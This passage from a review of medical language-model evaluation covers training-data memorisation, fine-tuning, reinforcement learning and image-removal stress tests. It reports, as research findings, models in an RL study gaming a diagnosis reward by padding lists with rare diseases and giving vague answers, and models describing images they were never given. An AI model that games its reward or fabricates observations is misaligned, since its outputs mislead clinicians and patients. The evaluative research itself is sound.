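| Hospital notes (MIMIC-III) | Me-LLaMA-13B | 30 tokens | 15.32% | 0.10% |
| Research abstracts | Meditron-7B | 30 tokens | 0.50% | 0.51% |
| MedQA exam questions | Med-Llama-3-8B | Missing option | 15.02% | 6.45% |
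| MedQA exam questions | gpt-oss-20B | Missing option | 18.76% | 14.15% |
| MedMCQA exam questions | Llama-3-8B | Missing option | 20.99% | 14.22% |
| Yale records, 50-token opening | Med-Llama-3-8B | 30 tokens | 4.63% | 0.00% |
| Yale records, 500-token opening | Med-Llama-3-8B | 30 tokens | 30.52% | 8.82% |

Most of these models date from 2023 and 2024, and the newest, gpt-oss-20B, came out in August 2025. Larger models memorised more. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meditron matched 21.78% of the guidelines, about twice the rate of the 7-billion-parameter version.

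Repetition in the training text probably explains much of the difference between guidelines and abstracts. Li and colleagues read 400 of the guideline passages from which Meditron-7B had reproduced at least 50 tokens, and 192 were standard disclaimers. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, found that near-duplicates also contribute to memorisation, each by up to 0.8 times as much as an exact copy. Hospital notes written from a template contain many near-duplicates, which the usual methods of removing duplicates leave in place.

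The baseline for exam questions is uncertain because the developers of Llama 2 and Llama 3 have not published their training data, which may include the questions. Li and colleagues therefore added the original LLaMA, whose fine-tuning data are public and contain neither question set. It regenerated only 2.80% of missing options on MedQA and 6.04% on MedMCQA. But LLaMA is older and may know less medicine, so its low rates don't prove that the newer models had seen the questions.

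Fine-tuning also teaches a model what exam options look like, which could raise the rate without any recall. Li and colleagues removed options only from training questions, so part of the excess may come from this general learning. Removing options from held-out questions as well, and comparing the two rates within the same model, would help separate recall from general learning.

The two tests can give different results for the same model. Med-Llama-3 regenerated 18.10% of missing options on MedMCQA, but only 0.19% of its continuations contained a 30-token match. A low match rate is therefore weak evidence that a model has retained nothing, especially when the training texts are short.

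Training choices also affect how much a model memorises. The published version of another model, PMC-LLaMA-13B, reproduced 30 tokens of MedQA questions in 18.20% of cases. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the same questions, the rate was 3.00%. They suspect that the developers trained the published version for too long.

### Fine-tuning on 10,000 hospital patients

The hospital records came from 13,000 patients of the Yale New Haven Health System, one per patient. Li and colleagues trained the models on 10,000 records to list a patient's diagnoses from the history of the illness and the laboratory results. They kept the rest for validation and testing.

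These private records were not in the untuned models' training data, yet untuned Llama 3 produced a 30-token match for 7.24% of them when given a 500-token opening. This shows how formulaic such notes are. Fine-tuning raised the rate to 28.17%. With a 50-token opening, the rate was 0.00% before fine-tuning and 2.29% after.

Fine-tuning also made the models better at diagnosis. The first diagnosis that Llama 3 listed was correct for 48.6% of test patients before fine-tuning and 54.8% afterwards. One of its first three diagnoses was correct for 69.0% of patients before and 71.4% afterwards. Some specialties had larger gains. In cardiology, for example, the accuracy of the first diagnosis rose by 11.0 percentage points.

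Memorisation and accuracy rose together for most of the training. Li and colleagues tested Med-Llama-3 after each epoch (one pass through the training data). Memorisation had risen substantially by the third or fourth epoch, while accuracy on new patients improved until the seventh. Between the seventh and tenth epochs, accuracy fell and the match rate, which measures memorisation, rose from 7.53% to 11.61%. Stopping at the seventh epoch therefore limited memorisation but did not prevent it.

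The fine-tuned Llama 3 also reproduced 3,192 identifiers in its 10,000 outputs: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The researchers had deliberately left identifiers in the training data. They found the reproduced ones with an automatic detector and checked each against the patient's record. Some of the names may be doctors' names, and a model could guess an age or copy it from the opening of the note. Without the same count for the untuned model, nobody can tell how many of the 3,192 were recalled from the training data. It is also unknown how many patients someone could identify from these outputs.

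A manual review of 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the original notes found 30 identifiers that the detector had missed and 98 other sensitive details, such as a history of substance use or a death in the family. Automatically removing names and dates would leave most of these details in the data.

### What survives further training

Li and colleagues also tested whether a model forgets earlier text when developers train it on something new. They fine-tuned Meditron-7B on exam questions and checked it again on the guidelines from its earlier training. They report that up to 87% of the memorised content remained.

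That figure is the overlap with 500-token openings, meaning the number of passages that both versions reproduced divided by the number that at least one reproduced. With 50-token openings, the overlap was 72%. The share of originally memorised passages that survived was somewhat higher, at about 93% with 500-token openings and 79% with 50-token openings. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its notes and later trains it for another task should therefore assume that most of the memorised text remains.

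Models can lose skills more easily than memorised text. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on medical questions raised the medical score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 0.353 to 0.448, but lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, from 0.918 to 0.364. Such a large loss is avoidable, since a modified method that trains on text sampled with the model's help kept the GSM8K score at 0.833 and gave a slightly higher medical score than ordinary fine-tuning.

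### Beneficial, uninformative and harmful memorisation

Li and colleagues divide memorised content into three types:

- Beneficial memorisation is accurate recall of medical knowledge, such as a guideline's diagnostic criteria or the side effects of a drug.
- Uninformative memorisation is recall of standard text, such as disclaimers and headings.
- Harmful memorisation is recall of patients' details, whole passages of clinical notes, or features of a dataset such as missing exam options.

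The three categories are based on what the model memorised and its consequences, and the same process in the model could produce all three. The labels also depend on use. A guideline's recommended dose is beneficial until the guideline changes, and then the same memorised sentence could harm a patient. The study also did not test whether the beneficial passages caused the improvement in accuracy. A model might reproduce a guideline when given its opening words and still not apply it to a patient.

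### What recall says about reasoning

A continuation test can't measure reasoning in the sense defined earlier, because it never changes the facts of a case. A model might reproduce a pneumonia guideline word for word and also apply it properly, rating pneumonia less likely when the radiograph is clear. Another might reproduce no training text but answer "pneumonia" whenever a case mentions "cough and fever". A model trained on the text of radiograph questions without the images would have to rely on such cues.

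The Yale results fit this view. No test patient appeared in the training data, so the model could not have found their diagnoses by recalling notes. The gain of 6.2 points must come from something that applies to more than one patient, which may be either medical knowledge or the way this hospital's doctors write notes and record diagnoses. This internal test can't distinguish between the two because all the patients came from one health system.

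Recall matters much more when the test case itself was in the training data, since a correct answer may then involve no inference. *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* checked for this by cutting off 106 case descriptions from a published casebook at two points, after the third sentence and halfway through, and asking the models for the exact next sentences. A close match would cast doubt on a model's diagnosis of that case. The lack of a match would not rule out recall, because a model can retain the diagnosis for a case without retaining the wording.

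Some medical models train on coded records (lists of diagnoses, tests and drugs) instead of prose. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2025) designed memorisation tests for these models that examine both the records a model generates and its internal representations. The tests are intended to distinguish harmful memorisation of a patient from ordinary generalisation, because an exact match with a training record is not enough to tell them apart.

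### Medical models against their base models

In early comparisons, medical language models often failed to beat their base models on new questions, which they should do if medical training gives them knowledge they can apply. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared seven medical models with their bases, giving each model three worked examples in the prompt. The medical model was better in 12.1% of model-task pairs, tied in 49.8% and worse in 38.2%. An extended version, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, 2024), tested ten medical models and added questions about clinical notes. On these questions, the medical models were better in 26.7% of cases and worse in 56.7%.

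*Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem not to be Superior to Generalist Models* (Dorfner et al., 2024) compared medical and general models on tests that were probably not in the medical models' fine-tuning data, including case challenges from two medical journals. The medical models mostly did worse, particularly on tasks that depended less on medical knowledge, such as summarising documents.

More recent comparisons are more favourable, but the result depends on the base model and the test. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) tested 13 medical models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Twelve had higher average scores than their base models across eight sets of mostly exam-style questions, and the researchers attribute the one exception to faulty model weights. They also built a test, MR-Bench, from 1,000 real hospital admissions. A model had to pick the missing medication,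 or the right procedures, from eight options. The table shows accuracy before and after medical training for five of the models.

| Medical model | Base model | MedQA exam questions | MR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | Gemma 3 | 46% → 60% | 37% → 27% |
| m1-7B | Qwen2.5 | 58% → 72% | 40% → 39% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | Qwen2.5 | 58% → 66% | 40% → 41% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | Llama 3.1 | 52% → 72% | 29% → 37% |
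| MedS³-8B | Llama 3.1 | 52% → 68% | 29% → 43% |

All five models improved on exam questions, but MedGemma-4B became much worse on real admissions and m1-7B became slightly worse. All nine models built on Llama improved on both. The two HuatuoGPT models used the same training method, which helped the weaker base model a lot but hardly helped the stronger one. Qwen3-8B, an untuned general model, had the highest average of the small models on both the exam questions and MR-Bench. GPT-5, which is far larger, reached 64% on MR-Bench.

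The researchers suggest that training data made from exams do not reflect the complexity of real records. The unfamiliar format could also contribute, since MR-Bench questions can have several correct options, while most exam questions have only one.

*Fully Open Meditron* (2026) gives the best case for medical fine-tuning. Every model its developers fine-tuned beat its base model, with average gains of 0.66 to 12.80 points across five tests, and the smaller models gained most. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus model also improved from 12.33% to 16.90% on MedXpertQA, a difficult set of questions kept out of training. The developers reasonably conclude that the gains do not come from having seen the test questions. But MedXpertQA also consists of exam-style questions, so a gain there does not show that the models would do better with real patients' records.

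### Reinforcement learning on small medical datasets

The fine-tuning described so far is mostly supervised. Developers give the model a question and a written answer, and training makes each token of that answer more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers, and a program scores them. For example, if the model writes four answers about a radiograph and two get the diagnosis right, scoring correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0 gives an average of 0.5. Training then makes the correct answers more likely because they score above the average, and the wrong ones less likely because they score below it.

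Reinforcement learning (RL) may cause less memorisation than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) because it gives the model no text to copy, but the studies comparing them have limitations. A 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues popularised the idea with the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that this paper used artificial tasks and trained the supervised models without long worked reasoning. Other comparisons trained models only briefly, or measured whether they kept old abilities rather than gained new ones.

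In the first medical studies, reinforcement learning generalised better than supervised fine-tuning. In *Med-RLVR* (2025), reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions matched supervised fine-tuning on familiar kinds of question and was 8 points more accurate on unfamiliar ones. *GMAI-VL-R1* (2025) reports a similar advantage for questions about medical images. In *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025), supervised fine-tuning gave models more medical knowledge but lowered a measure of how much each written step contributed to the answer, from 0.39 to 0.22. Reinforcement learning raised it to 0.42.

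Later studies with small datasets found that the gains do not always carry over to other datasets. In *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure*, Berger, Bergau and colleagues (2025) trained MedGemma-4B on chest radiographs from MIMIC-CXR. They used 2,000 for supervised fine-tuning, with explanations written by a larger model, and another 1,000 for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement step raised the model's score by 23% on CheXpert radiographs but lowered it by 19% on NIH radiographs.

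Berger and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning itself is the problem, because another model, trained similarly on about 50 times as much data, had the same weakness. Differences in labelling may be a better explanation. Neither test set came from the hospital that supplied the training images, but the training labels followed the CheXpert scheme, and the NIH used a different one. A model rewarded for matching CheXpert-style labels could have learned patterns specific to that scheme.

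In *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?*, Jeddi, Shaban and colleagues (2026) examined what reinforcement learning changes in models that read images. They measured how often a model's single best answer was correct, and how often at least one of 16 sampled answers was. Training on one kind of image mostly improved the single best answer, by making the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. The gain often extended to other views of the same organs, but it was smaller for chest radiographs and almost disappeared when the type of imaging changed, such as from CT scans to microscope images.

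The 16-answer measure gives little evidence of what a model knows when there are few options, because 16 random guesses among four options would include the right one 99% of the time. This problem does not affect the transfer results, since the single-answer scores show the same limits. Jeddi and colleagues recommend supervised training first, to widen what a model can do, and reinforcement learning afterwards. They used reinforcement learning on 8,000 questions to train a model that already had extensive supervised training, and its average score over six tests rose from 62.2% to 64.9%. *Disentangling Reasoning and Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) also found the combination better than either method alone, using 7,627 difficult questions.

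Skills learned through reinforcement learning on a very small dataset can transfer to other data. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) used this method to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 959 Chinese pathology cases. The model had to list possible diagnoses, request further tests and then choose one diagnosis. On 386 cases from other sources, 110 of them in English, its lists included the correct diagnosis more often than those of much larger models, and its final diagnoses were about as accurate as theirs.

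The same study shows how a model can exploit a reward. In the first round, a correct diagnosis at the top of a list earned 0.78 points if the list had two diagnoses and 0.73 if it had three. Because an extra guess lowered the score so little, models began adding rare diseases to every list. They also gave vague diagnoses that would match many diseases. Hua and colleagues added a penalty for both. Like shortcut features, these habits raise the score without any inference about the patient, but they come from the scoring rule instead of the data.

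Written explanations often improve more clearly than diagnoses do. *Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification* (2026) scored explanations by how much of the expected reasoning they contained. On one set of radiology reports, a Llama model scored 0.171 before training, 0.000 after supervised training and 0.647 after reinforcement learning was added. The model probably scored zero because it had been trained to output only disease labels and had stopped writing explanations, so the drop isn't evidence of worse inference. The later rise isn't evidence of better inference either, since an explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

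*KlinikeBench* (2026) found a clearer benefit from supervised fine-tuning than from reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B, a small model, had to question a simulated patient, order tests and make a diagnosis in 50 cases kept out of training. Supervised fine-tuning raised its diagnostic accuracy from 26% to 39% and the share of essential questions it asked from 39.7% to 77.5%. Reinforcement learning sometimes improved diagnosis further, but the researchers consider its gains uncertain. Their main comparison covers only the first 30 training steps, so longer training might have changed the result.

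In these studies, both supervised training and reinforcement learning can improve a model's results on new cases that resemble the training data. Gains at another hospital or on another type of image are much less reliable, and they seem to depend more on what the base model could already do and what the reward measured than on the training method. The studies therefore do not support a general rule that models memorise under supervised training and generalise under reinforcement learning.

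## Tests that remove or swap the medical image

Many medical benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, pair each question with a scan or photograph. Developers report the share of questions a model answers correctly as a measure of how well it reads images. Removing the images, the most extreme form of masking, is a simple way to check whether the score measures that. If a question depends on its image, a model without the image should refuse to answer or do no better than guessing. If it does better, the score partly measures something other than image reading.

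In an invented example, a question shows the chest radiograph of a 70-year-old smoker who has lost weight and coughs up blood, and offers five diagnoses. A model without the radiograph could still choose "lung cancer" because

- it saw the question and its answer in training;
- the patient's history makes cancer likely, as a doctor would also conclude;
- the wording of the question or the other options gave the answer away;
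- it guessed, which works one time in five.

The second route is sound medicine, and the other three say nothing about medical ability. None of them involves reading a radiograph.

### Removing the image

In June 2026, Topol, a cardiologist, announced that *Nature Medicine* had published stress tests that he and other researchers had run on models including GPT-5, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. His verdict was "They're not ready" (Topol, 2026). The figures below come from the researchers' preprint, posted in September 2025.

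In the first of six tests, the researchers removed the images from 1,141 questions from the journal *JAMA* and 743 from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). For the second, they picked 175 NEJM questions they judged impossible to answer without the image. Each question had five options. The table shows accuracy with and without the image.

| Model | JAMA | NEJM | 175 questions that need the image |
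|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6% → 82.9% | 80.9% → 67.6% | 66.3% → 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8% → 74.9% | 80.0% → 65.0% | 67.4% → 37.1% |
| o3 | 84.8% → 82.7% | 80.9% → 67.0% | 61.7% → 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 80.5% → 78.4% | 75.9% → 66.5% | 58.9% → 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% → 68.9% | 66.9% → 37.3% | 46.3% → 3.4% |

The small losses on JAMA are not surprising, because clinicians who rated the benchmarks for the researchers considered most JAMA questions solvable from the text. A high JAMA score is therefore weak evidence that a model reads the images, but it is not evidence of a fault in the model.

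GPT-5 answered 66 of the 175 questions correctly without the image (37.7%, with a 95% interval of about 31% to 45%). Guessing would be expected to give 20%, so luck can't explain the result. A model that knew 22% of the answers and guessed the rest would have scored about the same. GPT-4o scored far below 20% because it usually refused to answer. Refusing is the right response to a missing image, but it makes GPT-4o look like the worst model in a table that shows only accuracy.

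Some of these questions contain almost no text. In one, the only text is a request for the diagnosis and five options: carcinoid syndrome, dermatomyositis, endocarditis, lichen planus and porphyria. Without the photograph, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini all correctly chose dermatomyositis. The question may have been in their training data, or they may have learned that dermatomyositis, which causes a distinctive rash, is a likely subject for a picture quiz.

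### Changing the options

The third and fourth tests used the same 175 questions to look for the source of these correct answers. In the third, the researchers shuffled the answer options. Without images, GPT-5 fell from 37.7% to 32.0% and o3 from 37.7% to 31.4%, while o4-mini's score did not change. The researchers conclude that the models relied partly on where the right answer appeared. But GPT-5's drop was ten questions, which could be chance, and it still scored well above 20%. Position therefore explains at most a small part of the result.

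In the fourth test, the researchers replaced between one and four of the distractors with other plausible diagnoses and left the correct option alone. GPT-5's accuracy changed as follows:

| Distractors replaced | Without image | With image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| One | 33.1% | 69.7% |
| Two | 29.2% | 73.7% |
| Three | 24.3% | 86.3% |
| Four | 20.0% | 90.9% |

GPT-5 fell to the level of guessing with the new distractors, so its earlier success without images must have depended on the original ones. If it had only memorised "dermatomyositis" as the answer, it would have kept choosing that option. It may have recognised the full set of options from training, or the correct option may have stood out among them.

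The researchers take the rise in the right-hand column to mean that the image has more influence when textual cues are weaker. A simpler explanation is that the new distractors were easier to rule out from the image. The journal's editors presumably chose distractors that resembled the correct diagnosis, and the replacements may have resembled it less.

In another version, the researchers replaced one distractor with the word "unknown". Without images, accuracy rose by about 5 points for GPT-5 and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, and fell by 3 for o3. The researchers suggest that the models were eliminating options by pattern. Guessing could also produce a rise of about 5 points, because a model that ignores "unknown" chooses among four options instead of five, which raises its chance of being right from 20% to 25%. More worryingly, most models in the published examples still named a diagnosis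 without an image, even though "unknown" was available.

### Swapping the image

Removing an image tests whether a model can answer without it, while swapping the image tests whether the model's answer changes to match the new one. In the fifth test, the researchers kept the question and options but replaced the image with one showing another of the listed conditions, so that a former distractor became the right answer. They found the new images through a web search, matched them to the originals by image type and body part, and checked that each fitted its label.

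| Model | Original image | Swapped image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.8% | 47.5% |
| o3 | 76.7% | 52.5% |
| o4-mini | 71.7% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 41.7% |

The researchers take these falls as a sign that the models depend on learned associations between images and answers. The same figures also show that the newer models use the images a good deal. A model that ignored the image would give the same answer both times and be right at most once, so its two accuracies could not add up to more than 100%. GPT-5's add up to 135%, so it must have been right both times, changing its answer to fit the new image, in at least 35% of cases. This minimum is about 28% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29% for o3 and 9% for o4-mini.

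Accuracy may have fallen because the models repeated the original answers or because the new images were harder to read. Journals choose clear, typical pictures for their quizzes, and an image from a web search may be less typical. The published examples include both patterns. When the researchers replaced a photograph of dermatomyositis with one of porphyria, all five models were wrong and four of them still answered "dermatomyositis". In a question about a brain malformation, the researchers substituted an image of an aneurysm. All five models chose Paget disease, which was neither the old answer nor the new one, so they seem to have misread the image rather than remembered an answer.

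One way to separate the two causes would be to ask doctors the swapped questions. If their scores also dropped by 30 points, the images would be the cause. Another way would be to put the same images into new questions that no model could have seen.

### Descriptions of images that do not exist

In the sixth test, the researchers examined the models' written explanations. Some explanations justified correct answers with features that were not in the image. Others reinforced an early misreading in later steps, or described each region tidily but did not lead to the model's answer. These examples show that a model can misread an image and still give a convincing explanation, but because the researchers selected them, they can't show how often this happens. Asking models to reason step by step lowered accuracy on the NEJM questions and on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, for every model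 except o4-mini.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, studied the explanations models write when they receive no image. They call it a mirage when a model describes the missing image without expressing any doubt. They wrote 200 questions in 20 categories and sent them without images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. One question was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. GPT-5 judged which responses counted as mirages, so these rates depend on one model's judgement.

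The invented findings were often serious. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a skin mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain MRI, a chest radiograph and a pathology image, 200 times each, without attaching any of them. The model reported diseases much more often than normal results, and its diagnoses included melanoma and heart attacks that would need immediate treatment. The prompt was unusually misleading because it stated that there was one attachment, but a similar situation occurs when an upload fails and the software still reports an attached file. The consumer versions of these models noticed missing images more often, until the researchers added the same statement about an attachment.

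### Comparing accuracy with and without images

Asadi and colleagues also measured how much of a model's benchmark score survives without images:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%.

GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy across six benchmarks, three of them medical. The share ranged from 60% to 99% on individual benchmarks, with the medical ones at the upper end.

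The mirage score does not account for guessing, which matters most for yes-or-no questions. A model that scores 75% on these with images and guesses without them has a mirage score of 67%, even though its entire gain over chance comes from the images. The effect is smaller but still large for questions with five options. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 difficult five-option medical questions, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with images and 43.9% without, a mirage score of 67%. Subtracting the 20% expected from guessing from both scores lowers the ratio to about 52%.

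Some of the published figures also conflict. The paper states that every model, on every benchmark, gained less accuracy from images than it achieved without them. But according to its counts for a later step, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered only 758 of the 2,000 MedXpertQA-MM questions without images, or 37.9%. With images it scored 77.8%, a gain of 39.9 points. Its mirage score on this benchmark would be 49%, well below the reported average. The counts may come from a separate run, but they suggest that the newest Gemini model in the study depended on images more than the headline figures imply.

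### A text-only model that outscored radiologists

In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with about 3 billion parameters. They trained it on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about chest radiographs, after removing all the images. On a private test set, the model scored higher than all the frontier models and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

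Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so the test questions are unlikely to have been in its original training data. It must have learned patterns in how the benchmark's creators wrote questions and options. As a hypothetical example, they might ask for the location of a pleural effusion only when the patient has one. "There is no effusion" would then always be a wrong option, and a model could learn from the training questions alone to reject it.

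The comparison with radiologists is less impressive than it sounds because the text-only model had trained on 100,000 questions in the same style, while the radiologists and the frontier models had no such preparation. The test was also internal. The private test set came from the same benchmark, so the same patterns in how questions were written helped the model on both sets. The result shows that a developer could fine-tune a model on ReXVQA and report a score above that of radiologists even if the model couldn't read a radiograph, but it doesn't show that the frontier models ignore radiographs.

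### Telling the model to guess

Benchmark developers sometimes look for questions that don't need an image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues tested whether this method finds all such questions. They gave GPT-5.1 questions without images, either not mentioning the missing image or saying that it had been removed and telling the model to take its best guess.

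GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, a general academic benchmark covering 30 subjects, it did worse in 23 subjects, better in five and equally well in two. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model reasons cautiously from the text when told to guess, but also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark when it assumes that there is an image.

They acknowledge that they inferred this mechanism from the scores. The added instruction also asked the model to give its reasons, and any change in a prompt can affect accuracy. In another of their experiments, in tests without images, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher when the prompt named the benchmark, which supports the idea that memory of the benchmark plays a part.

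Filtering out questions that models can answer without the image will miss some of them. MMMU-Pro excludes questions that text-only models could solve, yet the three models that Asadi and colleagues later compared on it still answered 45% to 50% of its questions without images.

### Filtering the questions with B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues propose a stricter filter called B-Clean, for comparing a chosen group of models:

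1. Give each model every question without its image and without mentioning that it is missing.
2. Remove every question that at least one of the models answers correctly.
3. Test all the models, with images, on what remains.

An optional step trains a text-only model on the removed questions and discards any remaining questions that it can answer. The researchers skipped this step when they applied B-Clean to three models. The table shows accuracy with images before and after filtering. MicroVQA is a benchmark of microscope images.

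| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

B-Clean would remove many questions even if none were flawed. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions, and B-Clean would remove all of those. It removed 77% of MicroVQA and 74% of MedXpertQA-MM, so many questions probably did contain clues to their answers, but fewer than were removed.

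The filtered scores are also hard to interpret on their own. All three models got every remaining question wrong without the image, so a model that ignored images and always repeated its earlier answers would score 0%, not 20%. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA, which means it corrected some of its answers, though not many, when given the image. The filter also tends to leave difficult questions, including any with a faulty answer key, which no model can answer correctly by reading the image.

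Asadi and colleagues accept that the scores are only relative, since adding a fourth model would change the set of questions. They stress that the ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks. On both, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place, but the gap between them was one or two points, which could be due to chance with about 500 questions. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three.

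### Weak questions or weak models

These tests can reveal a fault in the questions, in the model, or in both. The text-only model's success on ReXVQA is mainly due to a fault in the questions. A model that scores well on a badly written benchmark may still be able to read images, but the benchmark can't show whether it does. Describing a radiograph that was never provided is a fault in the model, because the description would be false however well the question was written.

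The text of a case can also contain information that a doctor would rightly use. Suppose a model diagnoses 60% of cases from the history alone and 80% from the history and scan together. Its mirage score is 75%, even though the scan halves its error rate from 40% to 20%. A low mirage score isn't a sensible goal for such a model, because it could achieve one by ignoring the history.

Using a patient's history becomes a problem when it outweighs better evidence. *MEDSYN* (2026) tested 18 models on complex cases with several kinds of clinical evidence. The strongest models often matched or beat human experts at listing possible diagnoses, but when they had to choose one, their accuracy dropped much further than the experts' did. The researchers attribute this larger drop partly to the models' reliance on less informative text, such as medical history, and partly to their using some types of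 evidence less well than others.

The *Nature Medicine* stress tests show how easily the two kinds of reliance become confused. The preprint combines five of the tests into a single robustness score. The first test penalises a model for losing accuracy when the image is missing. The second uses questions that need the image and penalises a model for scoring above chance without it. A model that used images as intended would lose marks in the first test for behaviour that the second requires, so the separate results are more informative than the combined score.

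A fairer design pairs the same text with two images that have different correct answers, and gives credit only if the model answers both correctly. A model can't pass by relying on the text alone, since the text is the same in both cases. The swap test comes close to this design, but the difficulty of its replacement images is uncertain.

### Retests on newer models

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced most of the models in these studies. The most detailed retest builds on *PSF-Med* (2026), which asked nine models yes-or-no questions about medical images, wording each question several ways. Rewording changed the answer in 3% to 37% of cases, depending on the model. Some of the most consistent models answered without using the image. Consistency across wordings therefore means little unless a model's answer also changes when the medical facts do.

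In August, SAIL Lab (2026), which maintains the PSF-Med leaderboard, tested three newer models on the 500 hardest questions from each of its datasets. Each model answered with the patient's own radiograph, with a different patient's radiograph, and with no radiograph. The original answer still counted as correct after a swap, unlike in the *Nature Medicine* swap test, so a model that uses the image should lose accuracy.

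| Model | MIMIC: own / other / none | PadChest: own / other / none |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.6% / 61.8% / 44.4% | 87.6% / 71.0% / 62.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.8% / 56.2% / 62.8% | 72.0% / 57.6% / 73.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 66.9% / 56.0% / 43.3% | 75.3% / 63.0% / 68.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol seems to depend heavily on the image, but the 26-point accuracy gap on MIMIC exaggerates this. The model answered "yes" 72% of the time with the radiograph and only 17% without it. Since "yes" was correct for 58.6% of the questions, mostly answering "no" without the image lowered its accuracy below what always answering "yes" would achieve. With the image, the model was 12 points more accurate than a constant "yes". On PadChest, where "no" was the more common answer, the same comparison gives 28 points, which is much better evidence that the model reads the image.

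Claude Opus 5 was about as accurate without radiographs as with them, but the images evidently influenced its answers. On MIMIC, removing the image changed 28% of its answers, correcting 66 errors and introducing 66 new ones. Replacing the image with a different patient's radiograph lowered its accuracy on both datasets.

With its reasoning mode switched off, Opus 5 scored 82.2% on PadChest without images and 72.0% with them. The wording of the questions may explain part of its high score without images. The 500 PadChest questions use only 47 different wordings, so a model can do well if some wordings usually go with "yes" and others with "no".

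These results probably understate what the models can do. SAIL Lab limited Claude's responses to 64 tokens and the other models' to 256, and Kimi K3 lost up to 15.6% of its answers in the tests without images because it reached the limit. The questions were deliberately hard, so the gaps could differ on ordinary questions. In a third dataset, VinDr, every correct answer was "yes", so its accuracy figures are uninformative. SAIL Lab repeated the original test only for GPT-5 mini, which gave the same answer on MIMIC 92.5% of the time with the same image and 58.4% of the time with a different patient's image. For the other models, some of the changed answers may be random variation.

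Mercor, a company that sells data to AI developers, wrote 200 new questions in the style of MedXpertQA-MM. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.5% on the public questions and 64.7% on the new ones. Claude Opus 5 scored 79.8% and 64.1%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 83.5% and 62.7%. The models could have done worse on the new questions because they were familiar with the public benchmark, or because the new questions were harder. Mercor also has a commercial interest in showing that public benchmarks are inadequate. All the questions kept their images, so the test didn't measure how many of the new ones a model could answer without the image.

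## Tests that rewrite the clinical question

Swapping a radiograph tests whether a model's answer depends on the image. Researchers can similarly test whether the answer depends on the text of a case by editing the text and asking again. If the model is reasoning, as defined earlier, its answer should stay the same after an irrelevant edit and change after a relevant one.

### Irrelevant and relevant edits

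In an invented case, a 58-year-old bus driver has had crushing chest pain for an hour. His electrocardiogram shows that a clot is blocking a heart artery, and the nearest hospital that could open it with a catheter is four hours away. The question is whether he should receive a clot-dissolving drug, and on these facts he should.

For an irrelevant edit, the researchers make him a librarian, and the answer is still yes. For a relevant edit, they leave him a bus driver but add that he had a bleed in his brain last month. The drug could restart the bleeding and kill him, so the answer becomes no. Three models that all answered the original question correctly could respond differently:

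| Model | Original | Librarian | Recent brain bleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the facts of the case | Yes | Yes | No |
| Links heart attacks with clot-dissolving drugs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changes its answer whenever the text changes | Yes | No | No |

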